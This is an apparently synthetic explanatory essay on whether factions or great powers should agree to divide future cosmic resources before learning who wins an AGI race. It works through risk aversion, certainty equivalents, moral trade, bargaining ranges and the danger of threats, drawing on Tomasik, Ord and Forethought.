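# Agreeing to Divide the Future Before Anyone Knows Whose Values Will Win

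## The argument for agreeing on shares early

Several writers on the long-term future have argued that groups with opposed values should agree, before anyone knows which of them will win, to share whatever the winner controls. Brian Tomasik gave an early version of this argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). In his example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner can impose its values on everything humanity could ever reach. Tomasik, whose own concern is reducing suffering, thought both sides would do better to compromise than to race.

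### What the parties would divide

In the largest version of the proposal, the parties divide the matter and energy of the solar system and of the galaxies beyond it. The figures below come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Some 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each galaxy at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The probes would carry information and enough machinery to start a settlement, rather than people.

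On a smaller scale, a faction could hold lasting political control on Earth without owning any stars. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army and a bureaucracy made of obedient AI systems would remove that dependence, and that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one loyal model. Such control might last a very long time.

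A value system is a set of ultimate aims that ranks the ways of using all this. A person, a group, a state or an AI system can hold one. Tomasik lists a few groups whose values might compete: egoists who would like to run happy simulations of themselves, "fun theorists" who want to create minds that face ever harder challenges, and negative utilitarians, who would spend the computing power on finding ways to reduce suffering. A party is whoever bargains for a value system and has a claim to its share. A division is the assignment of shares that the parties agree on. Parties don't always correspond to value systems. The US and Chinese governments are obvious parties, but each governs people with many different aims, while animal welfarists have no government to bargain for them.

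### How one party could take nearly everything

The case for expecting a single winner begins with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at research to take over the work of improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that the world's research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, they reason, research as a whole will start to grow at close to the AI rate. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Robots that build factories that build more robots could speed up industrial growth in a similar way.

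A rising growth rate can turn a small lead into an enormous one, even if nobody attacks anybody. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one slightly ahead. The leader stays larger by a constant factor under steady exponential growth, but that factor increases if the growth rate keeps rising. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader has a head start of one unit of time. The leader's economy is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower's, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2.

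The leader could then make a temporary advantage permanent by buying up scarce minerals, building solar farms on the high seas or claiming resources in space before anyone else can get there. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which enlarged its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia still owes much of its power to that land. They also suspect that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, because of the distances and because a defender could surround a system with dust that would destroy anything arriving near the speed of light. If so, the first to settle a system could keep it indefinitely. They say they know of no standard treatment of the question.

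A party has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to take control against all opposition. A party has prevailed if it gains the power to decide what happens to most future resources, whether through such a lead or in some other way. The sharing proposal matters most if one party could prevail, because if power stays spread out, the parties can keep bargaining indefinitely and it matters much less when they start.

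### Before and after the winner is known

Ex ante means before anyone knows which party has prevailed, and ex post means afterwards. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* explains the difference using the example of insuring a house against lightning. The owner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but no insurer will sell one afterwards. An owner whose house never burns has lost money on the policy ex post, but may still have been right to buy it.

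MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If a country has a 20 percent chance of controlling everything and simply counts resources, the expected value of its gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is a fifth of the total (0.2 × everything + 0.8 × nothing). That equals the value of a guaranteed fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the US and China would still prefer the guarantee, for roughly the same reason that people insure their houses. They add that after the race, the winner has no incentive left to share.

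An agreement of this kind is mutually beneficial if every party expects to do better with it than without it, judging by its own values. Tomasik argues that compromise can be worth it even with a faction whose goals you find alarming, because without a compromise that faction might get everything.

### Six premises

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. **Nobody yet knows who will win.** At least two parties have a real chance of prevailing.
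2. **A winner could take almost everything.** Without an agreement, the losers would be left with very little.
3. **Each party prefers some sure share to its gamble.** There is a guaranteed portion, smaller than the whole, that it would accept in place of its chance at total control.
4. **The parties can agree on terms.** Some division gives every party at least the portion it would accept, and the parties can find it and settle on it.
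5. **Those with a claim to shares will still exist when payment falls due.** The people, states or movements that made the agreement, or recognisable successors, are still there to collect.
6. **The winner will pay.** Something makes the party that has prevailed hand over what it promised, whether that is outside force, a commitment it cannot undo, or its own reasons.

If all six premises hold, the parties should agree on a division now, because nobody can count on the first one staying true. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes the deadline as "early, or never".

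Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Almost any party and its rival would each swap an even chance of everything for a sure 99 percent, but they can't both have 99 percent. An agreement is possible only if the smallest shares the parties would accept add up to no more than the whole. Whether they do depends on how each party values extra resources and what it believes about the odds.

Premises 2 and 6 are also in tension. The more completely a winner could take over, the more a losing party stands to gain from having signed an agreement. But a more complete takeover also leaves fewer ways to hold the winner to that agreement, since losers who could easily enforce their claims wouldn't really have lost.

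All six premises are disputed, and supporters of early agreements share some of the doubts. Forethought considers resource-sharing deals between major powers or companies the most promising kind of early deal and also the hardest to bring about.

### How the idea developed

Tomasik drew heavily on ideas of Carl Shulman, another writer on AI and the long-term future, who had noted that aversion to risk encourages cooperation. The 2013 essay treats value systems as if they were people in a market, each seeking what it wants from stars, planets and computing power. It suggests that the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave. Factions could each take a region, or they could all send out one agreed payload everywhere, which would stop anyone from cheating by colonising more than their share. Tomasik saw the difficulty with premise 6 as well,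 and called for urgent research on how a compromise could survive once one faction has no opposition left.

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied a more general theory in *Moral Trade* (2015), which described exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. Suppose Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. In return Paul, who cares about poverty and doesn't think that animals matter morally, gives up meat. This is a moral trade because each side thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own moral view. Ord thought the main practical obstacle was trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway.

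Victoria and Paul can trade without any uncertainty about the future, because both have something to offer when they make the deal and either can walk away if the other stops. A party that has lost a race for everything has nothing to offer. It could have traded its chance of winning, but that chance was worth something only while the race was open. In an agreement on shares, unlike in moral trade generally, the parties exchange prospects, so they have to agree before anyone knows who will win.

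Forethought's 2025 papers combined the two lines of thought. In March, MacAskill and Moorhouse listed power-sharing among the problems that people cannot leave for a future superintelligence to solve. They argued that the chance to reach agreement also shrinks over time within countries. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but as it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will work to keep that power.

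In August the same two authors published Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which asks how good a future people with different moral views could reach by trading. Suppose most people hold common-sense ethical views and a small group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get a future very close to the best it can imagine. The authors are less hopeful about bargains between groups who think twice the resources are always twice as good. They also note that the result of any bargain depends on how much power each side has at the time and on what would happen if the sides failed to agree.

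The March 2026 paper is the fullest statement of the case so far. In its main example, the US and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while both are unsure which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected gains from a deal shrink as the odds become clearer, so even a country already well ahead does better to settle early if the terms are suitable. The paper also argues, apart from the parties' own interests, that someone unsure which values are right should be wary of betting the whole future on one set of them. A shared future leaves room to compare systems, exit a bad one and engage in moral trade later.

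### The case for waiting

Many people who think about these questions hold that nobody should settle anything so lasting until humanity has had time to reflect. Ord and MacAskill, who are also among the best-known advocates of this view, have argued for a "long reflection". The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this as a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what is of value before arranging the universe accordingly. Proposals for its length run from centuries to perhaps a million years. MacAskill has since put forward a broader idea, the subject of Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which is a state of society that is a good place to go on from. *Why viatopia is important* quotes a definition of it as a state where the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major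 decisions thoughtfully. On this view, dividing the galaxies early looks like a mistake, since people would be signing away vast resources before they understood what those resources were for, and might come to regret it. Forethought's 2026 paper accepts that early deals give up the benefits of later understanding, but argues that waiting is also risky, because one party may prevail while everyone is still reflecting, leaving the others with nothing to bargain with.

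## Why parties with diminishing returns gain from a sure share

Premise 3 is a weak claim on its own, since almost any party would accept some guaranteed share in place of its gamble. The insurance argument supports a stronger claim. If both parties have diminishing returns and agree on the odds, the smallest guaranteed shares they would accept always add up to less than the whole, leaving a surplus to bargain over.

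### A sure amount against a gamble

A value function *u* gives each amount of resources *r* a number *u*(*r*), which stands for how good the party finds it to have that much. A party has diminishing returns if each further unit adds less value than the one before. The graph of *u* then keeps rising but bends downwards, and mathematicians call such a function concave. Take any two different amounts *a* and *b* and any probability *p* between 0 and 1. If *u* is strictly concave,

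u(pa + (1 − p)b) > p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b).

The left side is the value of receiving the average amount for certain, and the right side is the average value of a gamble between *a* and *b*. Jensen's inequality extends this to gambles with any number of outcomes. If *R* is an uncertain amount and E is the probability-weighted average, then u(E[R]) > E[u(R)]. A party with diminishing returns would therefore rather have the average for certain than take the gamble.

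In an example from Forethought, a coin toss decides which of two agents gets 100 units and which gets 25, and each agent values *r* units at √r. Without a deal, each agent's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to pool everything and split it equally, each gets 62.5 units however the coin lands, which is worth √62.5, or about 7.91. The total is 125 units with or without the deal, so the gain comes entirely from removing the risk.

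The certainty equivalent (CE) of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the party finds as good as the gamble, so u(CE) = E[u(R)]. For these agents √CE = 7.5, so CE is 56.25 units. Either of them would therefore give up as much as 6.25 of its 62.5 units to keep the arrangement. Pooling helps risk-averse parties whenever their risks are less than perfectly correlated, not only when one agent's good luck is always the other's bad luck, as it is here. This is why people can insure one another without an outside insurer.

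### Two great powers and 10,000 units

In Forethought's numerical example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so *u*(*r*) is the base-10 logarithm of *r*, and going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Both agree that the US has probability *p* of winning.

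The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The race is therefore worth 4*p* to the US and 4(1 − *p*) to China. Turning these values back into resources gives

CE(US) = 10^(4p) and CE(China) = 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each power's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units, so each would trade an even chance of 10,000 units for any guaranteed amount above 100. Giving both powers 100 units takes 200 of the 10,000 and leaves a surplus of 9,800. An equal split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times its certainty equivalent.

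For other odds, the surplus is S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)). This surplus measures the room for agreement rather than new wealth, since the powers divide the same 10,000 units whatever the odds.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
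| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The US would accept 5,000 units as long as 4*p* is no more than log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. An equal split therefore suits both powers if the US's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range, a deal is still possible unless one side is certain to win, but it becomes very lopsided. If the US had a 99 percent chance of winning, it would insist on at least about 91 percent of everything, and China would accept as little as about 0.01 percent.

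### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

The surplus is largest at even odds, so evenly matched powers should settle quickly. Less obviously, a country that is already ahead or behind also loses something by waiting to see whether the race tightens. The proof has two steps.

First, shared odds have no predictable drift. If both powers put the US's chance at 50 percent and both expected tomorrow's evidence to raise it to 60, they should have moved to 60 already. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the general rule that a new observation may raise or lower a probability, but the expected change is zero. A sequence with this property, E[p(tomorrow)] = p(today), is called a martingale. Somebody who secretly knew that the US would win would expect the odds to climb. The powers don't know who will win, so they can expect the odds to move but can't predict the direction.

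Second, the surplus is a concave function of *p*, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))], is negative everywhere. Jensen's inequality then gives E[S(p(tomorrow))] ≤ S(p(today)).

Suppose the US has an 80 percent chance of winning today, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. Over the next year, evidence will move that chance to either 95 or 65 percent, with equal probability. The surplus would fall to 3,689 at 95 percent and rise to 9,577 at 65 percent. The average is 6,633, well below the 8,409 available now.

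This holds for any *u* that curves downwards, not only the logarithm. A party's expected value is a straight-line function of *p*, and applying the inverse of *u* to it gives the party's certainty equivalent in resources. Because *u* curves downwards, its inverse curves upwards, so each certainty equivalent is convex in *p*. The fixed total minus the two certainty equivalents is therefore concave in *p*.

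Economists have known a version of this result for decades. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community of risk-averse people who trade claims on an uncertain future, and an outsider who knows the outcome. The community would pay the outsider to keep quiet until trading was finished. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, note that no mutually beneficial trade in risk is possible once everyone knows the outcome. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, identified conditions under which better information makes everyone worse off.

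The same literature contains reasons for caution. Hirshleifer pointed out that when people also produce things, news can help them invest better, and this gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. Gottardi and Rahi studied markets in which people can't insure against every contingency. News still reduces the insurance available there, but it also helps people hedge the remaining risks, and either effect can be larger. *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* (Galanis 2016) showed that when people haven't thought of some possibilities, public information can leave some of them better off at the expense of others. A race to superintelligence presumably involves many such possibilities.

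So the proof covers only news about who will win. Learning what distant stars are good for wouldn't destroy any insurance, and it might help the parties write better terms. Unfortunately, both kinds of news would probably arrive during the same few years. Another of Hirshleifer's results offers some comfort to advocates of a long reflection, because it shows that people who have already made their trades have no reason to fear later news. Parties that settled their shares early could spend as long as they liked working out how to use them, but they couldn't undo the division if they came to think they had given up their claims for too little.

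### Who would still want to wait

One side can gain by waiting even as the surplus shrinks. Suppose the powers always split the surplus equally, on top of their certainty equivalents. If the US has an 80 percent chance of winning, a deal today gives it 1,585 + 4,204 = 5,789 units and China 4,211. After a year's wait, the US gets 8,154 units if its chance has risen to 95 percent and 5,187 if it has fallen to 65 percent. That averages 6,670, so the US would rather wait, while China's average falls to 3,330.

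Forethought expects this pattern in general. Both sides' certainty equivalents rise on average as evidence comes in, because they are convex in *p*, but the leader's rises by far more, so the side that is behind is the one that wants to agree early. Here the US's certainty equivalent rises from 1,585 to an average of 3,354, and China's from 6 to 13.

The leader can gain by settling. If China offers the US 6,670 units today and keeps 3,330, each side gets what it would have averaged by waiting, without risking the worse of the two bargains. Because both have diminishing returns, Jensen's inequality implies that they prefer this deal to waiting. The US would accept anything above about 6,503 units now, and China would offer up to 7,019 rather than wait. Forethought reaches the same conclusion through the Coase theorem, the principle that parties who can bargain freely will reach the arrangement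 that gives them the most in total. The bargain depends on the two sides agreeing about the odds and on China trusting the US to hand over China's share.

In the proof, *p* is a party's chance of prevailing in the end, which may be much higher than its present size suggests. If everyone can see that a movement will grow, its odds already include the growth, and it can demand a share to match today. Tomasik gave a reason for holding out that seems to conflict with this. He thought the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals was small but likely to grow, and that it shouldn't settle early for too little. He also thought moral opinion has foreseeable trends and doesn't move at random like a share price. But waiting makes sense only if the others don't believe the forecast, and it helps only if the forecast is right. Tomasik compared the choice to a start-up deciding whether to sell.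 Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the market valued it at less than that.

### How much depends on the logarithm

Forethought offers the two-power example as an illustration, and its logarithmic utility function is an extreme choice. It implies that a government with an even chance of controlling everything would trade that chance for a guaranteed share of slightly more than 1 percent.

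If each power's utility is the square root of the units it receives, as in the coin-toss example, the even-odds race is worth 0.5 × √10,000 + 0.5 × √1 = 50.5 to each. Each power would then need at least its certainty equivalent of 50.5², or about 2,550 units, to accept a deal, which is more than a quarter of the total. That leaves a surplus of about 4,900, half the earlier figure. At odds of 0.90, the surplus falls from the earlier 6,016 to 1,763. An equal split suits both powers only if the US's chance of winning is between about 30 and 70 percent.

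The logarithmic result is also very sensitive to what the loser keeps. At even odds, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the winner's amount times the loser's. The smallest share each power would accept rises to 1,000 units if the loser keeps 100 units instead of 1, and falls to 10 if the loser keeps a hundredth of a unit. As the loser's portion approaches zero, so does the smallest share a logarithmic party would accept, because the logarithm has no lower limit and total defeat becomes infinitely bad. With square-root utility, cutting the loser's portion from 1 unit to a hundredth only lowers the certainty equivalent from 2,550 to 2,505.

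When parties agree on the odds of winning, diminishing returns of any kind are enough to create a surplus. A surplus of 98 percent also requires the parties to regard losing as far worse than any disappointment about the size of their share.

### Which aims have diminishing returns

Some people's aims have steeply diminishing returns. An egoist in Tomasik's essay wants a single immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten in case of accidents. The rest of the universe is of little use to her, so she cares about the probability that a deal goes through, which could be vastly higher than her chance of winning a race for everything. Anyone who mainly wants the people now on Earth to survive is in much the same position, because keeping them alive would take only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources.

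Other groups have diminishing returns because they would address their most important concerns first. The deep ecologists might care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites, so the first part of what they get is worth more to them than the last. Someone who wants a flourishing Earth may also have diminishing returns. A 10 percent chance of twenty good worlds yields two on average, so anyone who would rather have one for certain has diminishing returns over that range.

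National security is harder to classify, and it would matter greatly in a deal between the US and China. A state has diminishing returns to security if it needs a certain amount to deter attack and gains little from more. But its safety also depends on what its rival has. In the logarithmic example, each power would accept 101 units and let the other have 9,899, which no defence ministry would consider safe. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper thought it more likely than not that military power will eventually grow more than proportionally with resources. If so, a state with a third of the total would be much less than half as strong as one with two thirds. Its value function might then be S-shaped, almost flat while its share is too small for it to defend itself, steep around the point where defence becomes possible, and flat again above that. Such a state would have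 good reason to accept a guaranteed equal split as insurance, but very little reason to accept a guaranteed 5 percent.

Self-interest doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that people might come to collect galaxies like stamps, always wanting more. As evidence that private wants don't run out, it notes that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. This is evidence against the idea that rich people satisfy their own needs and then turn to good causes, but it is weaker evidence about attitudes to risk, since a billionaire can keep finding things to buy and still refuse to stake the whole fortune on a coin toss.

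The assumption of diminishing returns is weakest for moral aims. The insurance analogy draws on experience with money, where each extra pound goes on something less urgent than the last. But a happy life is just as good for the person living it if ten billion others already exist. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism as an example of a view with no upper limit on value, since enough happy people will reach any total. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, even some views that don't simply add up wellbeing can behave this way. For example, if the universe already holds an enormous population, each new happy person raises average wellbeing by almost exactly as much as the one before, so a party that wants a higher average will value extra people almost linearly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*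 calls linear preferences "reasonably likely".

### One risk-averse side is enough

A deal can still go through if only one party has diminishing returns. Tomasik points out that ordinary insurance works like this. Customers want protection against the risk of losing their houses, and the insurance company hardly minds the risk of losing a few million dollars, so both gain from the policy.

Forethought works through a case with two people, Annie and Bob. Each will have 100 units if the future turns out rich and 10 if it turns out poor, with equal probability. Annie has linear values, so she values this prospect at its average, 55 units. Bob has logarithmic values, so he values it the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the future is rich and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises to 66. Bob's prospect is now worth the same to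 him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, even though his average falls to 44.

The same thing happens if one of the two great powers has linear values. At even odds, that power won't accept less than about 5,000 of the 10,000 units, while its logarithmic rival would accept anything above 100. That leaves a surplus of about 4,900, but the linear power gets at least about half of the total in any deal both would accept, and it could get nearly 99 percent by bargaining hard.

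## What is left to gain for values that always want more

A party with linear values considers twice the resources exactly twice as good, however much it already has. The insurance argument gives two rivals with such values no reason to sign an agreement, so any case for signing one early must rest on other grounds.

### A fair bet and a fair share

Let *R* be everything the winner would control, and suppose the loser gets nothing. Like the country with a 20 percent chance of everything, a party with linear values and a probability *p* of winning finds the race as good as a guaranteed share *p*, or pR. For a rival with linear values, the race is worth (1 − p)R. These amounts add up to *R*, so the surplus is zero whatever the odds. The only division both would accept gives each a share equal to its chance of winning, which leaves neither better off. In Tomasik's example, one party wants as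 many paperclips as possible and has twice the power of another that wants staples. Both find a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third as good as a race at those odds. They also lose nothing by waiting to agree, because the surplus stays at zero even if the odds change.

Some parties would prefer the race. Tomasik imagines one that believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this party, an even chance of using all the matter *M* within reach is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4. It wouldn't give up the race for less than about 71 percent of the matter, because 0.71² is about one half. Two such parties with even odds would need about 141 percent between them. More generally, if one party's chance of winning is p and the other's is 1 − p, they would need √p + √(1 − p) times the available matter, which is more than all of it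 unless one of them is certain to win.

A party like this can still make a deal if its rival will accept a small enough share. At even odds, it would want 7,071 of 10,000 units, and a rival with the logarithmic values of the earlier example would settle for 100. A rival with linear values would want 5,000, more than the 2,929 left over. Tomasik thinks parties like the first are rare, though a state that needs a large share before it can defend itself comes close.

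### Swapping stars for planets

Two linear parties can gain from a deal if they want different things. In Ord's example of moral trade, the vegetarian and the donor each ask for something the other can give with little sacrifice, and the exchange is worthwhile even if neither dislikes risk.

Tomasik applies the same idea to a race between two parties. One wants to run happy simulations and needs stars to power them. The other wants paperclips and needs planets for the iron and carbon. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The simulators value a star at 3 and a planet at 1, while the paperclip makers value a planet at 3 and a star at 1. Winning everything would be worth 400 to either side, so an even chance of winning is worth 200. An even split gives each side 50 stars and 50 planets, which is also worth 200. If the simulators then trade their planets for the other side's stars, each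 side's share is worth 300 to it.

The swap also works when one side is more likely to win. If the simulators have an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 320 to them. All the stars are worth only 300, so they would also ask for 20 planets. That leaves the paperclip makers with 80 planets, worth 240 to them, compared with 80 for their 20 percent chance of winning the race.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists several differences that could make such swaps possible even in a very advanced civilisation. One group might prize our own solar system while another doesn't care where its galaxies are. Some people would want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people alive today, while others would be happy to wait.

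Parties can also trade resources in one possible world for resources in another. In an example from Forethought's March 2026 paper, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units, and neither minds risk. There is a 10 percent chance that resources will do a hundred times as much good by Ava's values, while Ben values them equally either way. Before they know which case they are in, Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units in the high-stakes case in exchange for 6 of hers in the ordinary case. Ben's expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's rises from 545 to about 1,040. She can't do much better than double her expected value, because Ben has no more high-stakes units to sell. Two great powers of similar size would face the same limit.

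Some evidence suggests that many people would accept bargains over their principles. Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt in 1987 in return for protected areas in the Amazon, and more than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, cites these deals and reports two survey experiments with a combined 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to moral trades, such as a Democrat and a Republican both giving to a neutral cause instead of to their parties. People with stronger views were less willing. Respondents' main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at putting a price on beliefs. That discomfort may be much stronger for things people hold sacred. The surveys are only modest evidence about a division of the galaxies, since the groups competing for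 the long-term future may well be the ones with the strongest views.

Pelc also points out that people who trade over moral differences would still prefer that the other side adopted their view. In the example with stars and planets, trading is worth 300 and winning outright is worth 400. Each side therefore has a reason to keep trying to convert or defeat the other, even when the trade is good.

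### The cost of the race

Competing for control uses up resources that the parties could share if they agreed not to compete. The standard analysis is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), on why states fight when both would be better off agreeing beforehand to the result the war would produce.

Suppose that states A and B both have linear values and dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them c(A) and c(B). War is then worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B. Both states prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between

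p − c(A) and p + c(B).

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of fighting. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If fighting cost nothing, the range would shrink to the single point *p*, which is again the linear party's fair share.

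The costs in this formula are relative to the prize, which here is the reachable universe. A war that ruined the world economy would be a negligible loss to a party that values ten billion galaxies equally. But the expected loss from a risk that nobody wins grows with the prize. If a race had a 10 percent chance of destroying both sides, evenly matched linear parties would each expect 45 percent of the total, leaving a tenth of everything to bargain over. Such parties would gain from a peaceful settlement mostly because it lowers the risk of shared catastrophe.

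Fearon's result also assumes that neither side likes gambling. Two of Tomasik's brain-builders with even odds would accept an equal split only if each would lose at least a quarter of the value of total victory to the fighting itself. Fearon compares leaders who seek risk to compulsive gamblers, and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. In discussing disputes over things that are hard to divide, he notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. The brain-builders could likewise toss a coin for the universe and avoid the losses from fighting, though the loser would then have to stand aside. The bargaining range can also disappear if both sides expect to win.

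### Uses that serve both sides

The parties may find a way to use the same resources that both value. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists each put total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, so an even chance of winning is worth 50 to each. Under his compromise, the welfarists get rid of 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with insects that no larger animal depends on. The ecologists keep some of every species, along with robot animals and simulated ecosystems that leave out the suffering. Tomasik guesses that each side would find this about 60 percent as good as total victory, so each would get about 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

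The gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Suppose a shared use of resources achieves a fraction *a* of what one linear party could get from them and a fraction *b* of what the other could. Sharing beats dividing them whenever a + b is greater than 1. In the wildlife example the sum is 1.2. The rule also holds for unequal odds. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, the two sides could run half the world on the compromise and half purely as the ecologists wish. The ecologists would get 30 + 50 = 80, the same as they would expect from the race, and the welfarists would get 30 instead of 20.

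Two parties with equal power can at most double what each gets by sharing, and only if some use of their resources is nearly perfect by both their standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with two people who each own a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. A hundredfold gain from sharing would require a single use that is nearly perfect by the standards of a hundred value systems.

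In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that compromise would come close to doubling what linear values achieve. They expect agreement between moral views to weaken as people become better at getting exactly what they want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better health care today. With far more advanced technology, the first might want minds in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy. If each view's best use of resources is that specific, a compromise may achieve very little by either standard, and each party does about as well by keeping its own share.

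People whose views differ only slightly may have the least to gain from a deal with each other. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods at once, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. Two people who both want to maximise happiness could be in Annie and Bob's position if they disagree about which experiences are best. Similar values can also rule out useful swaps. If both sides valued a star at 3 and a planet at 1, no exchange of stars for planets could help one without hurting the other.

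There may be much larger gains when many parties share a minor interest. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which they value a thousand times as much as something everyone appreciates, such as flourishing civilisations. If each acts alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, each benefits from a million galaxies instead of one. Each galaxy is worth a thousandth as much to them as one full of their own simulations, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

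Two parties can't gain from funding a shared good together unless they value it more than half as much as their private one, and a sole ruler has nobody to coordinate with. In Forethought's model, one person with $100 trillion spends none of it on the shared good, while ten billion people who split the same wealth and coordinate spend about $99 trillion on it. Coordination is hard because everyone would prefer that the others paid. Forethought found no voluntary contract that reliably solves this problem, and it favours taxation. It also notes that people today seem to give away a fairly fixed fraction of their income however much good the money does, and coordination would not change how much such people give.

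### Which gains can wait until someone has won

Parties can save the resources a race would use up only by settling before they run it. Ava and Ben also have to trade before they know which units count, because Ben won't give up his high-stakes units for little in return once he knows they count. Swaps and shared uses don't depend on uncertainty. The simulators and the paperclip makers could exchange stars for planets a million years from now, when they understand both much better, as long as each side still owns some.

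If the simulators have already won everything, handing over the planets would be a gift, costing them 100 and giving the paperclip makers 300.

The possibility of trade gives linear parties a reason to agree on shares early. An even split with no later trading is worth 200 to each side, the same as the race, but splitting also lets them later make a swap that would raise both to 300. They could settle the shares now and decide much later who takes which resources. Such an agreement offers little to parties that want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

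A few benefits could remain even after one side wins completely, because the winner would give up almost nothing by providing them. Tomasik imagines a design for staples with room for paperclips inside. Before the race is over, the staple makers can offer to include some paperclips in exchange for a larger share. After winning, they could still include the paperclips, but he thinks that by default they wouldn't bother.

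### Threats

A division also leaves several parties able to hurt one another. Ord noticed a mild form of this problem in moral trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over some of his resources. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be if Alice had never existed. He could turn down an ordinary trade and be no worse off.

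A few carried-out threats could do enough harm to outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose that, by the victim's values, resources spent on carrying out a threat do fifty times as much harm as the same resources would normally do good. In the example with 100 stars and 100 planets, using half a percent of all resources this way would reduce the value of the outcome for the victim by 100, which is everything it gained by trading. The ratio of fifty is only an illustration, but Forethought gives reasons why it could be high. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. Even if nobody ever carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to people willing to make them.

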